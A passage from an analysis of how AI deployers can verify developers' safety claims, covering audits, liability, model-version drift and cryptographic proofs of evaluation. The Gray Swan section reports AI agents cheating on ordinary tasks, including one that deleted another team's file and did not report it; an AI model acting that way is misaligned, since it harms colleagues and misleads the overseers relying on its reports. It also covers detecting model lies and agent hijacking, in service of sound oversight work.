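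Readers can examine the index, but it wasn't METR's best evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. This is believable, because METR had seen data that a rival would pay for. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from training, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. Outside Anthropic, only METR can judge whether any of the redacted material was merely embarrassing. METR says the redactions leave readers depending on its judgement more than would be ideal.

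The right to report redactions was important because it let METR publish a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that much of the case is missing. Without that right, they would have seen the benchmark index and might have taken it for the whole argument.

An earlier review gave readers more to check. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of any public reports of such automation supported it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. A pass or fail verdict would have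 hidden the most useful finding, that Anthropic had reached a sound conclusion from weak evidence.

A vendor can take some reassurance from the fact that Anthropic let outsiders compare its private and public accounts and publish criticism, which makes gross misreporting on the subjects they reviewed less likely. The vendor can't infer anything about fraud tests, which METR didn't review. METR also found significant faults in the research sections of both the February and August reports, and the vendor shouldn't assume that the rest of Anthropic's reporting is more accurate. METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which it summarised in September, is closer to what a customer needs because it covers a version that customers can buy. But METR mainly studies whether AI agents might act against their developers' intentions, so someone else would have to check whether the model helps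 fraudsters in Polish.

### What happens when the audited company pays

Most commercial auditors work for the company they audit. The best experiment on how this affects their honesty took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator.

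In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. They worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for 233 of the plants, selected at random. For those plants, the regulator chose the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

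Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors invented them. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference wasn't simply due to some firms being more honest than others. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

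The old reports were almost worthless as evidence that a plant complied. Out of 100 plants, 41 comply, but auditors pass 93. Even if all seven that fail deserve it, 52 of the 93 that pass are over the limit. A plant with a clean report therefore has at most a 44% chance of complying, compared with 41% for a plant picked at random.

An AI developer that hires its own auditor creates much the same incentive. The auditor wants to be hired again, so it is tempted to report results that just meet a release threshold such as "usable help in fewer than 1% of attempts", as the Gujarat auditors were with the particulate limit. Repeat measurements should be easier than in Gujarat, because a second auditor can regrade the same stored transcripts, whereas a chimney's emissions change from week to week.

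Other features of the experiment don't transfer as well. An engineer can measure how much dust leaves a chimney, but two competent teams can get very different results from the same model, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that the first auditor cheated. Random assignment also needs many auditors, which Gujarat had, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and some of those specialise in a single danger. The regulator could punish plants for excess pollution, while most deployers can only switch to another developer. Finally, the experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show whether any one of these changes would be enough.

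The finding that payment affects auditors' honesty probably does carry over to AI, since it rests on a conflict of interest rather than anything specific to pollution. Its implications for a charity like METR are less clear. METR doesn't need the developer's money, but the developer still decides whether to give it access, much as plants under the old Gujarat system chose their auditors as well as paying them.

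Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pay into a common fund for assessments, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. This would break the link between one developer's fee and one auditor's opinion. But the companies would have to give up control over the fund's spending, or they would collectively be choosing their own assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest further safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers.

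### May a deployer rely on an auditor's report?

Suppose an auditor carelessly approves fraud tests that never took place, and the bank loses $2 million. In England, the bank would probably have no claim against the auditor. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought a company whose audited accounts showed a profit. Caparo alleged that the company had really made a loss and that the auditors had been negligent. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because they had prepared their report to help the shareholders as a body supervise the company's managers, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

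The judges accepted that an adviser can owe a duty to someone who isn't a client. For that duty to arise, the adviser must know that its statement will reach that person, or an identifiable group, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that they are likely to rely on it. An opinion addressed to the public on a developer's website would rarely meet this test.

Auditors can sometimes owe a duty of care to a third party if they don't disclaim responsibility to it. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay* (2002), a Scottish court let a lender's claim proceed against auditors who allegedly knew that the lender would use the accounts and hadn't issued a disclaimer. Auditors responded by routinely adding disclaimers to their reports. California's approach is similar to the one in *Caparo*. In *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992), the state's Supreme Court allowed claims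 for negligent misrepresentation only by people whom the auditor meant to influence in a particular transaction or type of transaction.

Lenders and buyers of companies deal with this problem by asking for a reliance letter, in which the professional who wrote a report accepts a duty of care to a named reader. The letter usually limits liability, often to the amount the client could claim. Auditors also use letters with the opposite effect, which let someone see a report on condition that they don't rely on it, so readers need to check which kind they are signing. Auditors likewise restrict the use of SOC 2 reports.

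Individual letters would be impractical for a model with 10,000 customers. The developer's contract with the auditor could cover them all at once:

> The Auditor knows that the Developer will give the Auditor's report to Relying Parties, who will use it to decide whether and how to deploy the Model. A Relying Party is any business that uses the version named in the report, directly or through other companies, and has accepted the terms in Schedule A. The Auditor owes each Relying Party a duty to prepare the report with reasonable skill and care, and each Relying Party may enforce this clause. The Auditor must promptly tell Relying Parties if it withdraws the report or learns that a condition of the report's validity no longer holds. Except for fraud, the Auditor's total liability to all Relying Parties for the report is limited to $20 million.

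The opening sentences establish that the auditor knows who will read the report and why, which was missing in Caparo. The words "directly or through other companies" cover the bank, which is three steps from the developer. Schedule A would contain a promise of confidentiality and the bank's acceptance of the cap. The bank would also need a term in its own contract with the vendor forbidding the vendor to switch to a new version until the bank has a report it may rely on for that version.

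The cap would cover ten losses of $2 million in full. If a hundred customers suffered such losses, each would recover a tenth of its loss. Auditors would charge for accepting this risk, and a charity that publishes its work for free would probably refuse it. The clause would also give an auditor that could owe $20 million to the readers of a careless report a reason to report findings its client dislikes, which Gujarat's auditors did not have.

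### Auditors under the White House accord and Illinois law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire external auditors. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed in September 2026, set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports deadlines that followed in December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

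These pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet the hiring deadline before any audit had begun. That deadline also falls awkwardly, a month before the standards are due. The company writes those standards itself, so an auditor that checks only compliance with them would have no reason to object if they left out fraud.

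Under the published commitments, a company may choose and pay its own auditor and need not give customers a report. The board committee is the only reader they provide for, and its review need not include the auditor's report. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so an arrangement like the one with METR may be enough to satisfy it. That might be better for customers than a conventional audit that only the directors see, because METR publishes its conclusions.

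Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Developers will then be unable to avoid scrutiny by not inviting an auditor, which is an advantage over the accord and METR's voluntary arrangements.

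A legal requirement alone doesn't make an audit honest, however. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, but they were corrupted by the plants' power to choose and pay the auditor. A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. If a developer releases a new version every two months, a January report will be five or six versions old by December. A bank also couldn't assume it could rely on a report prepared to satisfy a state law. Under the reasoning in *Caparo*, the auditor would owe the bank no duty of care unless it had prepared the report for customers as well.

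A vendor renewing its contract before 2028 could ask the developer to agree, when appointing its auditor under either scheme, that the audit will include fraud tests and that customers can read the report. The developer has to pay for the audit anyway, so these additions would cost it much less than a separate audit.

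## What can a deployer establish by its own tests or by technical proof?

A vendor that can't persuade the developer to add fraud tests to its audit can still send the model a few thousand fraud requests and count how often it helps. The count is evidence about how the model behaves, not about whether the developer tested it. The model might pass all the vendor's tests even though the developer never ran any, or fail them after the developer tested thoroughly, saw the same failures and released it anyway.

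The vendor can sometimes use its own results to check the developer's. Suppose the system card reports that the model gave usable help with fraud in 1% of attempts, but the vendor repeats the published method and gets 8%. Then the card describes a different version of the model, leaves out something about the method, or is wrong. The vendor can't tell which, but it can ask the developer to explain this specific difference.

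Deployers' tests are most useful for checking the claim about the system as deployed. The bank can test the finished assistant on dummy accounts, with the vendor's instructions and the address-changing tool, neither of which the developer has.

### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the bank makes 3,000 attempts to get help with fraud and all of them fail. The true failure rate of the safeguards, *p*, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

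(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

At that rate, 10 million similar uses would produce 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the bank would need about 3 million attempts without a failure. It could probably afford the computing, but it would struggle to write 3 million meaningfully different fraud requests.

The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 requests are independent and are a random sample of what the model will receive in use. If they are rewordings of 30 scripts, the model will probably treat all versions of a script alike, so the bank has something closer to 30 independent attempts, for which the bound is about 10%. Real fraudsters also don't choose their requests at random. Once one finds a wording that works, others copy it, and the failure rate can jump without any change to the model.

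Small tests are much better at finding frequent failures. If the assistant gives usable help in 8% of Polish attempts, 50 attempts have a 98% chance of revealing at least one failure. The bank would need many more attempts to compare two versions, about 2,300 on each for an 80% chance of noticing that an update has doubled the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

### What outsiders miss without access to the model

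A deployer normally sees only the model's replies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this limits an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks, and varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and its level of access to the model. At the lowest level, a probe received only the model's answer. At the next, it received the probabilities behind the answer, and after that the activity of the model's hidden layers, which do the intermediate calculations.

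One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an outsider with enough queries can measure it well.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect a developer that reported the model's answer to a different input. They scored each probe by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With access only to the model's answers, the score stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the probe could make. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised it by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by a further 0.06.

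The remaining task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe with no hidden layers scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer, a probe scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. But probes that had scored 0.99 with full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, and more training data often made performance on those lies worse.

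Measuring how often an assistant helps fraudsters is most like estimating the gap, because the bank wants an average over the assistant's replies. It can therefore make up for its lack of access with more attempts. It can't do the same if it suspects that someone is treating its test requests specially. (The experiments on prediction gaps and manipulation used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so their exact figures wouldn't carry over to a chatbot.)

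### Gray Swan's public tests

A small vendor needn't do all the testing itself. On 1 December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks, whose contents the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The table also draws on InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

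| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a bank that knows only that its assistant runs on "Gemini" knows very little about this risk. Small differences between models matter less, because repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent. The results also can't show what a developer knew. Google may have measured a similar rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash before releasing it, or may never have measured it.

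The tracker is a good way for the bank to rule out models, but it doesn't replace testing the assistant. Its most prominent benchmarks cover chemical and biological weapons, cheating, and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. For example, an agent that cheats in half its runs is a poor choice for changing customers' addresses, regardless of its record on fraud.

### Why the served model may differ from the tested one

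Gray Swan's results help the bank only if its assistant runs on the model that Gray Swan tested. A host may quantize the model (store its numbers less precisely to save memory and computation), the developer may add or remove a filter that blocks certain requests, and the vendor may rewrite the system prompt.

Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that testing each of these parts separately misses what they do together. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's messages about late nights, another company's classifier reports a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to that crisis. A passing complaint becomes a formal report, though each part did roughly what its maker intended. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this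 happens, but it gives the bank a good reason to test the whole assistant.

The model's name may not show which version is running either. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine developers and seven hosts disclose about changes to models after release. They call a change silent if it materially affects users and nobody publicly discloses it.

| Practice | Developers, out of nine |
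| --- | --- |
| Offer dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Publish safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Document a name that stays fixed to one version | 5 |
| Permit outside benchmarking under their terms | 3 |
| List which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Name the exact version they evaluated | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Let an outsider match a reply to the evaluation of the model that wrote it | 0 |

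DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't state whether that is the same as the version dated 7 August 2025 that customers could request. Anthropic names the version it evaluated, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

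Hosts add differences of their own. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Together AI was the only host to disclose the precision at which it stores each model's numbers.

Abraham and Bucknall studied what developers disclose, so the zero in the last row doesn't mean that any developer swapped a model after testing it. Their finding is still a problem for the claim about the version now served, because even a conscientious developer gives its customers no way to confirm it. One author did all the scoring, and the other then checked the evidence behind it.

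### Detecting a substitution or an update

A customer can watch for changes to a model by regularly sending it the same short requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study that did this hourly for more than four months on 189 services from ten providers. The study recorded the probability that each model gave to the first word or word fragment of its reply, and flagged 37 sudden shifts as suspected changes. When the researchers asked some providers about them, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

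Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so the study is weaker evidence about models like the bank's. Some developers, including Anthropic when researchers checked in March 2025, don't show customers these probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text of the replies. It looks for requests to which the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, because even a slight change to the model will change how often it gives each one. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses text alone.

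These methods can show that something changed, but not whether the new model is less safe or whether the original was the one advertised. Identifying a model from its replies is harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a full-precision model's text from that of its quantized version. The classifiers did no better than chance, at about 50% accuracy, although the same approach had reached about 98% in earlier work on telling different models apart. Asking the model its name didn't help, because a quantized model gives the same name as the original and a system prompt can make a model give a false name.

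A dishonest provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) tests for this by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that substituted 10% of replies, using 200 requests that cost under $0.16. In one of the other three, it never detected substitution at that rate. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The vendor doesn't have the weights of a closed model, but a developer could use such a test to check the hosts that sell its model.

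Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise familiar test questions and have the genuine model answer only those. The vendor should therefore keep its test requests private and make them look like its customers' ordinary messages. The terms of six of the nine developers also restrict benchmarking, or restrict competing use broadly enough to discourage it, so the vendor may need written permission from other developers besides OpenAI.

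### Clauses on versions and changes

Some vendors can fix the version without negotiating, by requesting a dated model name instead of a general one. That doesn't stop a host from changing a filter or quantizing the model, so a vendor with bargaining power could ask for more:

> The Supplier will serve only the model version, numerical precision, filters and standing instructions identified in Schedule 1. It will give 30 days' notice of any change to these and keep the old configuration available during that time. It may make an urgent safety fix at once but must describe the fix within two days. If the Customer reports a suspected change, the Supplier must say within five days whether one occurred and, if so, what it was.

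Abraham and Bucknall suggest a similar approach for regulation. A change to a prompt, filter or other component would require disclosure, measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

The exception for urgent fixes is important because a version that never changes keeps its weaknesses. If the developer discovers a phrase that unlocks fraud scripts, the bank wants the new filter that day. The last sentence of the clause deals with replies like those from Lambda and Nebius AI. Regular monitoring gives the vendor a reason to ask, and the clause obliges the supplier to answer.

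Staying on one model version only postpones the next round of tests, because developers eventually retire old models. Retirement dates can also vary by supplier. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. A vendor should therefore schedule its tests around the retirement dates of the company that serves its model.

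### Tests by large partners

Some intermediaries are powerful enough to test a model before they offer it, as Microsoft did with xAI's Grok 4. Tom Warren reported in The Verge in August 2025 that some of the early results were very bad. Microsoft made the model available to its cloud customers the following month. A vendor that buys Grok through Microsoft could ask Microsoft for those results, since it has a contract with Microsoft but not with xAI.

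Microsoft and OpenAI went further and set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. But even a close partner can skip the procedure. In 2024, the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

These reviews are evidence that someone other than the developer looked at the model. But the partner also earns money from the release, and it has no duty to tell a bank what it found unless a contract requires it.

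### How to prove which model someone tested

A developer could prove to strangers that a particular model got a particular result, without showing them the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It computes this short code, called a hash, from the whole file. Changing a single number in the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the weights.
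2. The developer runs the evaluation in a way that it can't falsify. It can use secure hardware, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Or it can produce a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that a calculation was correct and which doesn't reveal the secret numbers that went into it.
3. The chip signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test set to the result. (With a zero-knowledge proof, the proof itself makes this link.) The developer publishes it in a log that nobody can quietly edit.
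4. Whenever the model answers a customer, the server supplies evidence that the model has the same fingerprint.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that uses secure hardware. The developer encrypts its model and sends it to a sealed area of the hardware, and the auditor does the same with its test set, so neither sees what the other sent. This removes two of the main objections to an ordinary audit, which are that the auditor might leak the model and that the developer might train on the test set.

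The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's secure processors, using 500 requests from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the cost of ordinary processors without the sealed area.) The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, so a customer would wait nearly two minutes for a 200-token answer. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with the same security features to cut the extra cost to about five times.

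Using the prototype for evaluations would cost much less than using it for customer service. A fraud test with 600 replies of 500 tokens each would cost about $17 and take just under two days.

The researchers had to quantize the model to fit it into memory. Their method can certify that the quantized version came from the full one, and the developer may then serve the full one. The fingerprints of the two versions differ, and the customer has to assume that they behave alike. In the prototype, the quantized version scored 51% on a general knowledge test and the full one 59%, though their rates of toxic replies were close. Everyone must also trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack such chips.

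### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip, but until recently it was very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November. A provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. Proving takes 70 to 95 times the normal amount of computing, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

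Other researchers have reduced the computation that proofs require by giving something up. *Sable* (2026) doesn't hide the weights, so it suits an auditor who is allowed to see them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random sample of the model's layers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces the usual cryptographic guarantees with an assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random samples of the calculation against the arithmetic that providers actually use.

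| System | Largest model | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashProve | About 400 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the text | Proves a whole-number approximation of the model |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | About 15 to 25 seconds per 1,000 tokens | Doesn't hide the weights |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion, in a single run | Depends on how many layers it samples | Checks only some layers |
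| *Towards Verifiable AI* | 7 billion | Milliseconds, against 388 seconds for an older system | Weaker assumptions |
| Song | 0.6 billion for a complete proof | 450 seconds of graphics processing | Tolerates substantial cheating by default |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their overheads aren't directly comparable. FlashProve's overhead would be acceptable for a few hundred test replies, but not for every conversation with the bank's customers. A provider could prove one reply in a hundred, chosen at random afterwards, which would add nearly as much computing as reading all the text in the first place.

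Song criticizes FlashProve because real services don't use whole-number arithmetic, so on long texts an honest provider's reply may not match the version it can prove. Song's own system has a limit that matters more for safety, which is that at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many samples. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and says it does not cover small changes to the text, although changing a few words can turn a refusal into help.

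### What a proof leaves open

A technical proof can confirm a test's result, but it can't make the test any better. For example, a developer could prove that its model refused 600 fraud requests even if all of them were in English and none was longer than a sentence. If the program that grades the replies misclassifies a polite fraud script as a refusal, the signed result will include that error.

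A proof also can't show that the developer published all its results. Suppose a model fails by giving usable help in 5% of attempts, and the developer runs twenty different sets of 50 requests. Each set has about an 8% chance of producing no failures, so the developer has an 80% chance of getting at least one clean set. It can then publish only that set, with a genuine proof. A public log of every secure run wouldn't prevent this, because the developer could test on ordinary machines first and use the secure one only when it expected to pass.

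Deployers can partly solve the problem by choosing the test themselves. Several banks could commission a fraud test, send it to the secure hardware in encrypted form and have the developer agree beforehand to publish the result, whatever it is. The developer couldn't prepare for requests it had never seen. The cryptography would keep the test secret and prevent the developer from falsifying the result, but a contract would have to require publication.

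The assistant may still differ from the model covered by the developer's proof, because a fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the vendor's system prompt, a host's filter or the address tool. Song's commitment includes hidden instructions as well as weights, so a vendor could commit to its own instructions. The bank would still have to test what happens when the assistant uses the tool.

Proofs also do little to verify past tests unless the developer left a dated record. A developer can rerun an old evaluation on the same weights and prove the result, but that doesn't show that it ran the evaluation before release. To fix this, it could publish a fingerprint of the model and another of the complete test record on release day, which would cost almost nothing. An auditor who later received the files could check that nobody had altered them since. Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and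 Bucknall's study, already identifies each model it serves by such a fingerprint.
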